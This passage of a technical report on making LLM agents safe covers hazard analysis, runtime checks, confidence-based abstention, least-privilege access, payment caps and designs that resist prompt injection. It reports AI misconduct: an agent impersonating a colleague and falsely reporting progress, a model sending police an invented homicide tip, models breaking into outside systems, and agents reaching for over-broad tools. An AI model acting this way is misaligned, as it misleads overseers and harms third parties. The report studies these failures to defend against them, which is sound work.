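STPA, in turn, misses anything left out of the control drawing. A log that can fill up and silently drop records is easy to leave out because it controls nothing. An FMEA includes the log because it is a part of the system. An FMEA can also find faults like the one at Knight Capital, where a server never received the new code, although such faults are easier to identify after an accident.

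The division is not strict. The three highest-ranked failure modes in the analysis by Nair and colleagues concerned people: staff skipped a check, staff left it to someone else, or nobody was assigned to do it. The team found them because it examined the steps of the clinic's workflow as well as the software. An FMEA of the refund agent should therefore also have rows for the refund team.

### Stating where the system is meant to work

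Both analyses grow with every new thing the system might have to do. To limit them, Khlaaf borrows the *operational design domain* from automated driving, which is a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without stated conditions, because it has too many possible uses, so each intended use needs a separate assessment.

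Doshi, Hong and colleagues make much the same case for narrow agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026). The wider an agent's job, the harder it is to say precisely what it must never do.

The retailer might write that its agent handles:

- requests in English from individual customers in the United States;
- orders of up to $500 from the past 12 months;
- returned, damaged or undelivered goods;
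- no more than 15,000 requests a day.

The team can now leave out currency conversion, business contracts and old price lists. It still has to decide what happens to requests outside these conditions. Such requests would normally go to staff.

A stated boundary only helps if something checks it. Software can easily check an order's value and date, but it takes judgement to recognize that a customer asking for a refund is also reporting an injury. The model will sometimes miss this, so the analysis has to include that case even though it lies outside the intended use. The retailer also has to repeat part of the analysis when conditions change, for example when it starts selling in Canada.

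### What published analyses have found

Several recent studies apply these methods to AI systems, and language models now do much of the listing.

| Study | System analysed | What came out | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | An assistant that recommends hiking trails | 1,159 hazards, merged into 50 | Their own review |
| Doshi and colleagues | A calendar agent with three tools | Two requirements, turned into exact rules | A formal model of the agent and its tools |
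| Tetteh and colleagues | Several systems, including their own analysis tool | 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system | Repeated runs with models from five vendors |
| Nair and colleagues | A radiotherapy planner, not itself a language model | 190 suggested failure modes, 79 kept | Expert review, then feedback from two clinics |

Long lists of hazards now take little time or money to produce. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 1,159 hazards from 145 losses in a few minutes for less than $2. Some were useful surprises, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Others fit the definition less well. For example, "lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing safeguard more than a hazard. The researchers designed safeguards for three of the 50 merged hazards. When they analysed their own monitoring plan, they found that it did not ensure anyone would regularly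 look at the dashboard. Monitoring doesn't help if nobody checks it, as with the 97 emails that went unread at Knight Capital.

A long list of possible failures may still have gaps, and few studies can measure them. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), which uses models to extract the material for an STPA, notes that no structured dataset of STPA results exists for comparison. When the extractions were tested against reference answers, precision (the share of extracted items that were correct) fell steadily as the number of extraction queries grew. Adding queries to check the extracted items removed some of the false ones.

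Nair and colleagues have perhaps the best evidence that models find failure modes people miss. They discarded 44 of the 190 suggestions as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates. The remaining 79 were absent from two earlier analyses of the same planner, in which human experts had found 68 and 290 failure modes. Two clinics in South Africa considered several of the top-ranked ones plausible, though they had not encountered most of them. The study had no comparison group, so another session without models might also have found new failure modes.

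The models were less useful for scoring. Their average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 for the experts, mainly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. Part of the gap may be because the team kept the higher-scoring version whenever it merged duplicates. But *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, also reports inconsistent scores from language models. For now, it seems sensible to let models suggest rows and have people score them.

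The choice of model also affects how much the analysis finds. Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own tool and derived eight rules for governing it, such as keeping a log of every model call. When they had models analyse the tool's design, a strong pair recovered all eight and a weaker pair recovered three. An earlier apparent jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

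Doshi and colleagues tested whether the resulting rules work. In their example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent reveals the reason when it emails colleagues about the new time. The researchers wrote rules about which data may reach an email and modelled them in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is strong evidence that the rules prevent the hazards in the model, provided the system labels private data correctly, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody wrote down. The researchers had also not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

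### When several agents share the work

The retailer might split the job between three agents: one reads the request, one applies the returns policy and one pays. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that having agents work together can make their existing failures more or less common and can create failures that none of them would have alone.

The best-known list of these failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built by studying records of agent teams at work. It has 14 failure modes in three categories:

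- *System design issues*, such as disobeying the task specification or repeating steps.
- *Inter-agent misalignment*, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent reported.
- *Task verification*, such as stopping early or approving a wrong result.

The categories are most useful for deciding where to put checks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches them to the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test for whether the job is finished. In the retailer's team, the reading agent might leave out that an item arrived damaged, causing the policy agent to decline a valid claim. A form with a required field for the item's condition might prevent this error, but better instructions for the paying agent would not.

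The categories can also show what a change has improved. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used them to compare small models before and after training them to work together. The share of conversations with coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, while the share with design failures stayed at about 88%. These figures call for some caution because a model assigned the labels, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when they see the same output.

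Before a system is built, the MAST taxonomy is more useful for prompting designers to consider possible failures than for predicting which ones will occur. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that designers may be able to predict the likely failure modes from a team's configuration. But one of the three failures it matches to MAST has no clear place in the taxonomy.

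The list also reflects the systems it was drawn from, which mostly used GPT-4-generation models and had their agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some of these agents' failures were not in MAST, and three MAST failure modes did not occur. If the retailer's agent starts negotiating with customers' own agents, the team will need more than these 14 prompts.

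### Can anyone list the failures of an open-ended agent?

*ARGOS* (2026), a method for deriving safety requirements for robots, states the main objection to listing failures in advance. Analysts usually start from a fixed set of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but a robot that follows open-ended instructions has no fixed set, because each instruction can create new behaviour. The refund agent has the same problem, since customers can write anything.

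The agent can take only five control actions, so asking four questions about each gives 20 cases to consider. In the tool built by Tetteh and colleagues, ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of action and question, and the model must either describe an unsafe case or justify why none applies. The team also doesn't need to know every cause of a failure. A rule that each reference number is paid only once prevents a repeat payment whether the agent misread a message, followed hidden instructions or hit a software bug.

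This answer depends on having the right list of actions. In the same tool, a model drafts the control drawing freely, and an action it leaves out gets no slots. PocketOS could easily have listed changing web domains but not deleting production data, because Crane did not know the token allowed deletion. A team should therefore build the list from what the agent's credentials permit rather than from what the agent is supposed to do.

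Failures that come from combining actions are harder to find. Reading a calendar and sending an email are each harmless alone, but together they can leak private details. Five actions make 25 ordered pairs, which a team can review in an afternoon, but 625 sequences of four. With rules about where data may go, like those of Doshi and colleagues, the team doesn't have to consider each sequence separately.

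The answer is weakest for agents with very broad tools. A coding agent may have a single action, "run a command", that can do almost anything the computer can. Asking what happens if the agent runs the wrong command is barely more specific than asking what could go wrong. The retailer can analyse its agent because "issue refund" does one thing, but the designers of a coding agent would first have to divide "run a command" into narrower actions.

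## Making errors visible while the system runs

No list of failures is complete, so some errors will appear only once the agent is handling real requests. If the agent misreads the rule about return deadlines, the retailer has about 12 hours to find and stop the error before the loss passes $50,000. The error is hard to find because a wrong decision to pay has the same form as a right one. The payment service would confirm that the account exists, send the money and report success 2,000 times a day.

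Many faults in ordinary programs stop the program or produce an error message, though some give no sign. A language model that lacks a fact can generate a plausible one and carry on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done. Both the renaming and the message had gone through, and two of the results the agent received contained evidence of the mistake.

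### What 95 failed runs contained

The same researchers looked for this pattern in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions, and seven came from the records behind MAST, the list of multi-agent failures. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure, then checked whether anything in the run contradicted it and whether any agent reacted.

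- The error usually entered early. In the Who&When runs, the median was 18% of the way through.
- In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.
- In 29 runs (31%), an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong.
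- No response fully removed the wrong information. Typically the agents made a new plan and kept the assumption that had caused the trouble.

The researchers also found an unexpected failure involving the *harness*, the ordinary software around a model that passes it information, runs its tools and records what happens. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the Who&When collection (45%), the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the coordinating agent and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Anyone reading only the answers would have seen a wrong answer and no sign of a crash. For 21 of those 25 runs, Who&When lists another agent as the cause of the failure.

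That last result comes from a simple text search, so it is solid. The others depend on a language model, Claude, which read each run and filled in a record with 38 fields. The study reports no human annotation under the same rules. Claude's choice of the first error was at most one step from the step human labellers had called decisive in 59% of the 88 Who&When runs, and it was earlier in 37 of them. This is only moderately reassuring, though the two labels also have slightly different definitions.

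The sample has other limits. The tasks were question answering and programming in sandboxes, closed test environments, so they can't show how errors spread through real systems. Every run had also failed, so there were no successful runs to show how often good runs contain apparent contradicting evidence too. A check that stopped the agents at every contradiction might stop a lot of good work. Still, the study gives designers a reason to look first at information the system already has.

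### Checks that run alongside the agent

Claude also judged which kinds of check would have caught each error. The researchers did not rerun the agents with these checks in place, so the figures are informed guesses.

The easiest check is on the form of the agent's output. With *typed outputs*, the agent has to fill in fields such as an order number, a reason from a fixed list and an amount, instead of sending free text to the payment service. Ordinary software rejects the request if a field is missing or the order does not exist. This is a *gate*, a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. It would catch some invented values. In the study, agents sometimes passed a tool a dummy value such as "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. But most wrong refunds have the right form. An amount of $50,000 is valid unless the field has a maximum, and a payment under the misread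 rule would pass.

After each action, the harness can check the actual state of the system instead of trusting the tool's reply. For a refund, it would check the payment ledger to confirm that the order now has exactly one refund of the approved amount. This would reveal duplicate or missing refunds. In the chat example, the list of sent messages would have shown that the question never reached Turner. Claude judged that checks of this kind would have detected the error in 43% of runs.

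The check has to report a slow payment as pending, not failed, or the agent may pay again. It misses wrong requests that were carried out correctly, including every payment made under the misread rule.

Some errors begin with an invented fact. To catch these, the harness can store a source with every fact the agent uses, such as the order record and the time the agent read it, and reject any fact without one. In the study, this was the most direct check in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other check. It also helps with the outdated returns policy, because a program can compare the stored version number with the current one. It doesn't help when the agent misreads a genuine source. About a tenth of the runs went wrong because an agent misread or dropped something it had been shown.

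A *stall rule* stops a run when the agent repeats itself or makes no progress for a set number of steps. The agent waiting for Turner would have triggered one long before turn 81. The response to a stall matters as much as detecting it. Magentic-One, one of the systems in the study, had a loop detector that often fired, but the agents then changed their next action and kept the assumption behind the loop, so the loop came back in another form. A stalled refund request should therefore go to a member of staff rather than back to the agent with the same notes. Stall rules don't prevent fast errors such as a mistaken $50,000 refund, which takes only one step.

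An independent judge had the widest reach in the study, covering 74% of runs. This second model reads the evidence the first one ignored, although both models can miss the same errors.

Each of these checks covers a single run. *Reconciliation* compares many results with a record that the agent cannot write to. For example, a program could compare the money that left the retailer's bank account each hour with the refunds the order system had approved. If the agent were paying every valid refund twice, the first comparison would show about $25,000 going out against $12,500 approved. If halting payments took another hour, the retailer would lose about $25,000 in duplicate refunds over the two hours, half its limit.

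The misread rule is harder to detect, because the bank and the order system would agree. The program would have to work out each return deadline without using the agent's reading of the policy, then compare it with the date the warehouse received the item. It would then find about 83 late returns in the first hour. A program that can make this comparison after payment can usually make it before, so the retailer should turn the comparison into a gate. Reconciliation is most useful when the other record arrives late, or when nobody thought of the error in advance.

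Comparing the agent's decisions with other records misses almost all wrongly declined claims, because no money moves when a claim is declined and so no other record conflicts with the decision. To find these errors, the retailer would have to ask staff to decide a random sample of declined claims again. The agent declines about 4,000 claims a day, of which 60 are valid, so a sample of 200 would contain about three wrongly declined claims and take 10 hours of staff time at three minutes each.

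Once staff have found one bad refund, they need to find the rest. This is the main use of a log that links each action to its cause. For every refund, the harness would record:

- the customer's request and the versions of the model and the returns policy;
- the facts the agent used, with their sources;
- the result of each check;
- the payment's reference number, and which component produced each output.

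Staff could then search for all payments made under the same clause of the policy. Recording which component produced each output would also have shown that the answers after the Who&When crashes came from the harness. A log can't show why a model made a choice, and like the emails at Knight Capital, it is useful only once a person or program reads it.

### A false police tip that took ten weeks to find

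*Detection time* is the time from the first wrong action until a person notices it or an automated check flags it. It can be long even at a company that specializes in AI.

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police, which the model used to submit an invented sighting. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police dated the tip to 18 July and said that Anthropic had told them about it on 7 October, giving 28 September as the day it discovered the incident. By these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the error and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says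 Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own report gives the notification date as 8 October.

ABC News reports that the test's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. They did not ban submitting forms. A check of the output's format would have found nothing wrong, and a check of the real state would have confirmed that the tip had arrived. A rule about sources might have caught the error, because the model wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" when, as Bot Mutiny reports, the page contained no description. A daily search of the logs for forms submitted to live websites would probably have found the submission within a day.

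The website also kept its own record of the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found this record after Anthropic told them about the submission. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic did not control that safeguard, and officials have not explained why the website marked the tip as spam.

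Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the tip with other cases of "submitting a sensitive form on a real website". The company considers the cases in the report much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed earlier, in which Claude models gained access to outside organizations' systems during security tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a break-in that went unnoticed for about seven months. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August, while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident dating from January. Anthropic then scanned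 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The evidence of the January break-in had been in the logs the whole time, so recording more would not have revealed it sooner.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that, in tests, blocked every case in the report. Blocking known cases is a sensible minimum, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block new ones.

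### Acting only when confident

Another way to make errors visible is *abstention*. The model gives each answer a confidence score, and the system acts on the answer only if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it passes the case to a person. The threshold is hard to choose because answers with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily right 90% of the time.

Suppose that 1,000 of the retailer's 10,000 daily requests are claims for damaged goods, which the agent judges from a photograph. These are its hardest cases. It gets 6% of them wrong, which accounts for 60 of its 100 daily errors. The retailer wants wrong automatic decisions on no more than 2% of damage claims. It takes 999 past claims that staff have already judged, runs the agent on them, and counts what would have happened at several thresholds:

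| Threshold | Claims the agent decides | Wrong decisions | Share of its decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | 60 | 6.0% |
| 0.80 | 820 | 31 | 3.8% |
| 0.90 | 640 | 19 | 3.0% |
| 0.95 | 410 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% |

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing among them. Pick the lowest threshold *λ* for which

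[*n* / (*n* + 1)] × *R*(*λ*) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

Here *n* is the number of past cases, *R*(*λ*) is their average loss at that threshold, *B* is the largest possible loss on one case, and *α* is the target. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and anything else as 0, then *B* is 1 and the rule becomes

(wrong decisions + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.02,

which allows at most 19 wrong decisions. If a threshold of 0.89 leaves 20, the retailer has to choose 0.90.

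The extra 1 stands for the next claim, whose outcome nobody knows yet. The rule counts it as wrong, so at most 20 of the 1,000 claims, old and new together, can be wrong. If the new claim is no different in kind from the old ones, it is equally likely to be any of the thousand, so its chance of being one of the 20 is at most 2%. Counting it as wrong can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never adds wrong decisions. By the same arithmetic, a 2% target requires at least 49 past cases. With fewer, even a perfect record can't meet the target, and the agent would have to pass on everything.

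At a threshold of 0.90, the agent refers about 360 damage claims a day to staff, which adds 18 hours of work. Its wrong decisions fall from 60 a day to about 20, saving the retailer about $2,000 a day before counting wages and any mistakes by the staff. The guarantee holds however poor the confidence score is, but with a poorer score the agent has to refer more claims to reach the same target. If the scores were random, it would have to refer about two thirds of them.

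The promise limits the agent's wrong decisions to 2% of all damage claims, but 3% of the claims the agent decides itself are decided wrongly. Customers whose claims go to the agent may care more about the second figure. The standard rule can't control that figure, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. In the table, the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong rises from 2% to 4% between the last two rows. This could happen if a few customers sent stolen photographs of obviously broken goods, which the agent would accept with high confidence.

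Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can fail by any amount when the loss behaves like this. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two repairs. One replaces each case's loss with its worst value at any stricter threshold, which keeps the guarantee but can be very cautious. The other makes the same change to the average loss, which is less cautious, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of very many cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee follows from stability, which roughly means that one more case hardly changes the outcome. A loss that never rises is one way to get stability. For a loss limit in dollars, the retailer needs only the simpler target, since its losses depend on the total number of wrong decisions.

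The guarantee is also an average, taken over the past cases that the team happened to draw as well as the new one, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. So an unlucky set of 999 claims can produce a threshold that lets through more than 2%.

A medical imaging experiment illustrates how much results vary. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the rule to a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss no more than 10% of the polyp area on average. They set the threshold on 1,000 images, tested it on another 781, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. The system responded to uncertainty by marking a larger area, not by passing images to a doctor.

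A hospital could use the same rule to let software report clear scans and send the rest to a radiologist, but it should set the threshold using only scans that show disease. If it used all scans and 1 in 100 showed disease, a program that reported every scan as healthy would be wrong only 1% of the time and would meet a 2% target. With 999 scans that show disease, the hospital would choose the most permissive threshold at which the software reports at most 19 of them as healthy.

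### When new cases stop resembling old ones

All of this assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Formally, the old and new cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. The polyp experiment met this assumption because the researchers pooled five public datasets and split them at random, so it does not show what would happen at a new hospital with a different camera.

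*Drift* is a change in the cases over time. Suppose customers start sending AI-generated pictures of broken goods. With the threshold still at 0.90, the agent might wrongly decide 40 claims in 1,000 instead of 20, and the rule would not detect the increase. The number of claims passed to staff might even fall, since a generated picture can show the damage very clearly.

The retailer can look for drift by having staff judge a random sample of 100 of the agent's own decisions on damage claims each day. Normally about three would be wrong, and after the change about six. That difference could easily be chance on any one day, but over a week staff would find about 44 wrong decisions instead of the usual 21, which is hard to miss. By then the extra errors would have cost about $7,000, well within the limit, and the checking would have taken five hours of staff time a day.

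The retailer would then need a new threshold. Until it had one, it could send every damage claim to staff. That would take 50 hours of work a day, but the first day would produce 1,000 newly judged claims that the retailer could use to set the threshold.

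## Limiting what the system can do

Access limits reduce the harm an error can do before the checks described so far stop it. They work even if nobody knows how the model will behave, because the designer can assume that the agent will repeatedly send the most harmful command its credentials allow. For example, if the refund agent's credentials only let it return up to $500 for an existing order, to the card that paid for it, no command it sends can move $50,000 to a stranger.

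The underlying rule, which security engineers call *least privilege*, is that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. Few organizations follow it closely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for hosting code, where 99.8% had more access than they needed. Excess access tends to persist because the people who hold it rarely use it, but an agent may well use it, as one did with PocketOS's token.

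### Narrowing access

An agent is valuable because it is flexible, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this tempts developers to give it a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. The simplest remedy is to leave out the tools the agent doesn't need. The refund agent, for example, doesn't need any commands the retailer's payment service may offer for adding bank accounts or changing where money goes.

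Leaving a broad tool available "just in case" is risky. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of tasks. The study also made narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but in 35 it chose one after trying two narrow tools. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little once tools began to fail.

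Among the remaining tools, those that only read data are safer than those that can change it. The refund agent has to read the order database but not change it. Its read access needs limits too, so that it can't show one customer another's order. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a furniture retailer's chatbot with the same problem. One solution it proposes is to block access to every other customer's data during the session.

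The designer can also restrict what the agent passes to a tool. If the agent supplies only an order number and the items concerned, the order system can look up the price and the card. The agent then never enters an amount, so it can't misplace a decimal point.

Test and live systems need separate credentials as well as separate data, or an agent working on one can damage the other, as happened at PocketOS. The retailer's test agent should connect to a payment service that moves no money and use credentials that the live service rejects.

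Credentials should also expire. IMDA recommends giving an agent authority that lasts for one session or a set time, can't be passed on, and never exceeds the authority of the person granting it. One of its examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and a limit on the total bank transfer. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and account numbers stay inside that hardware, so the agent can't leak them.

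Terminal 3 sets the ceiling at base pay plus a margin, which limits how much the company can overpay in total. The ceiling alone would not stop an agent from overpaying one employee and underpaying another by the same amount.

### Containment in layers

Some agents need a tool that can do almost anything. A coding agent that runs commands is the usual example, and removing the tool would remove the agent's purpose. The alternative is to limit the place where the commands run. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe nested layers of containment, which might look like this for a coding agent:

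| Layer | Limit | Damage still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Commands run in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the computer | Anything inside the sandbox |
| Files | The sandbox holds only a copy of the project | A ruined copy |
| Network | Connections go only to approved sites | Harmful requests to those sites |
| Rate | The agent can make 30 outside calls a minute | Slower harm |
| Budget | The agent can spend $20 a day | A $20 loss each day |

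At PocketOS, limiting file access might have been enough, because a sandbox with only the files needed for the task would not have contained the token.

A limit bounds the loss only if it applies to every way of taking the action. Railway's 48-hour delay covered its dashboard but not the API call the agent used. The retailer could make the same mistake by putting the $500 cap in the agent's refund tool. The cap would then not apply to store credit, replacement goods or a second agent with its own access to the payment service. The cap belongs in the payment service, where it covers every payment. Store credit and replacements need their own caps. To check for gaps, the team can list every credential that can move money or goods and trace which limits apply to each.

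### Capping refunds

Narrow access can't stop the agent from issuing too many ordinary refunds, since issuing refunds is its job. For that, the retailer needs caps on money. Suppose the payment service allows at most $18,750 of refunds in any 60 minutes, which is 1.5 times the normal $12,500. At normal volume, this leaves room for

$18,750 − $12,500 = $6,250 an hour

of wrongful refunds on top of the valid ones.

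An error that adds more than this trips the cap. If the agent pays every valid refund twice, the total for the past hour reaches the ceiling after 30 minutes, when the duplicates have cost $6,250. The worst error that stays under the cap adds just under $6,250 an hour, so it reaches the $50,000 loss limit in

$50,000 ÷ $6,250 per hour = 8 hours.

The retailer therefore has 8 hours to detect and stop any overpayment that the cap doesn't catch, including one caused by an error nobody has thought of. If stopping it takes an hour, the retailer has to detect it within 7 hours.

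This assumes that payments stop once they reach the cap. If the payment service holds back only the excess, duplicates and valid refunds share the hourly limit of $18,750. Half of that, $9,375 an hour, would go to duplicates, and some customers with valid claims would have to wait.

The misread deadline rule adds only $4,167 an hour, which brings the total to $16,667. This never triggers the cap, so the retailer still has to find the error by other means within 12 hours.

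The bound is also weaker in quiet hours. The example has so far assumed that requests arrive evenly around the clock, but fewer arrive at night. If valid refunds fall to $2,500 an hour at 3 a.m., the same ceiling allows $16,250 of wrongful ones. The loss could reach $50,000 in about three hours, probably while few staff are working. The retailer can instead set each hour's ceiling at 1.5 times what it normally pays at that hour, which would be $3,750 here. But then three $500 refunds beyond the usual amount would exceed it. The ceiling should also be based on past weeks rather than the number of requests arriving, or a flood of false claims would raise it.

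A separate cap for each claim type leaves less room for errors to go unnoticed. Suppose returned goods normally account for $7,500 an hour, undelivered goods for $3,750 and damaged goods for $1,250. A cap on returns at 1.5 times normal would be $11,250 an hour. The misread rule affects only returns, and it trips this cap after 54 minutes. But if returns normally came to more than about $8,300 an hour, the error would again fit under the cap. A longer period also helps, because chance variation evens out over a day and the cap can be set closer to normal.

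| Cap | Every valid refund paid twice | Misread deadline rule |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | Never trips | Never trips |
| $18,750 in any hour | Trips after 30 minutes, $6,250 lost | Never trips |
| 1.5 times normal in any hour, for each claim type | Trips after 30 minutes, $6,250 lost | Trips after 54 minutes, $3,750 lost |
| $330,000 in any 24 hours | Trips after 2.4 hours, $30,000 lost | Trips after 7.2 hours, $30,000 lost |

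Each extra cap needs upkeep. For example, someone has to raise the daily cap for post-Christmas returns and remember to lower it afterwards. The order system should set the claim type where it can, for example from the warehouse's arrival records. If the agent chooses the type, its errors can move refunds into a category that hasn't reached its cap.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a support worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so its software caps how much any one customer can receive. This limits the loss from a customer who lies repeatedly, but not the loss from the misread rule, which is spread over 2,000 claims a day. No cap on payments helps customers whose valid claims the agent declines.

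### Rules in software and instructions in a prompt

The retailer's $500 refund limit is more reliable as a check in the payment service than as an instruction in the agent's prompt. Writing "never refund more than $500" in the prompt takes a minute and needs no change to the payment service, but the model may not follow the instruction. A correctly written check refuses every refund above $500. IMDA advises companies to "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits". A deterministic limit always gives the same answer to the same request. Where a company has to use a less reliable limit, IMDA recommends adding more monitoring or human review.

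Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, put an agent's rules in the prompt and counted how often it broke one that software could have enforced. They used three sets of test tasks: airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant and medical records. Depending on the model and the test, the agent broke such a rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. On the airline tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the figure from 52% to 20%. Newer models would probably do better, but a lower rate isn't enough for a company that can't accept a single violation.

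The researchers then enforced the rules in software, which rejected every call that broke one. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One likely reason is that an agent can see from a rejection what was wrong and try again, instead of finishing with a bad result.

Software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The medical rules came from a language model rather than a hospital, so the exact share means little. Software couldn't enforce the other 33 requirements. For example, it can't easily tell whether an agent has invented a fact, or whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation.

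For rules like these, a separate model can check the agent's actions. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, trained one to judge whether each tool call complied with a company's policy. The best version cut successful attacks by 40% to 44% compared with putting the policy in the agent's prompt, and it blocked fewer legitimate requests. More than half of the attacks that succeeded against the prompt still succeeded, so a checking model is a poor substitute for a cap where one is possible.

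### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The refund agent reads text written by strangers, and some of it may contain instructions meant for the model. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports OpenAI's view that such attacks may never be fully solved. A designer can still limit what a successful one achieves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to arrange this:

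- *Action-selector:* the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results.
- *Plan-then-execute:* the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data.
- *Map-reduce:* a separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no.
- *Dual LLM:* one model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools.
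- *Code-then-execute:* the model writes a program in advance, and the program calls the tools and the model without tools.
- *Context-minimization:* the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. If the assistant commits to its plan before reading the calendar, a malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email but can't add a second recipient.

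The refund agent needs a small change to this design, because the request itself comes from the stranger. A plan based on the customer's message would not be safe, so the retailer should write one plan for all requests. A model without tools reads the message and fills in the order number, the items and the type of claim. Ordinary software then checks the order and the deadline, and pays. A hidden instruction could put false information in those fields, but a customer could do the same by lying.

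CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to agents whose tasks vary. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a program.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls it.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it.
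4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the company's policies and allows or refuses the call.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. For the retailer, this could confirm that every path to a refund for returned goods includes the warehouse check.

These designs also prevent some legitimate work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which one agent hands out work to others. The table shows how many of 112 industrial maintenance tasks each team completed. The last column comes from a separate test with 949 attacks on each model. Multi-CaMeL is the researchers' extension of CaMeL.

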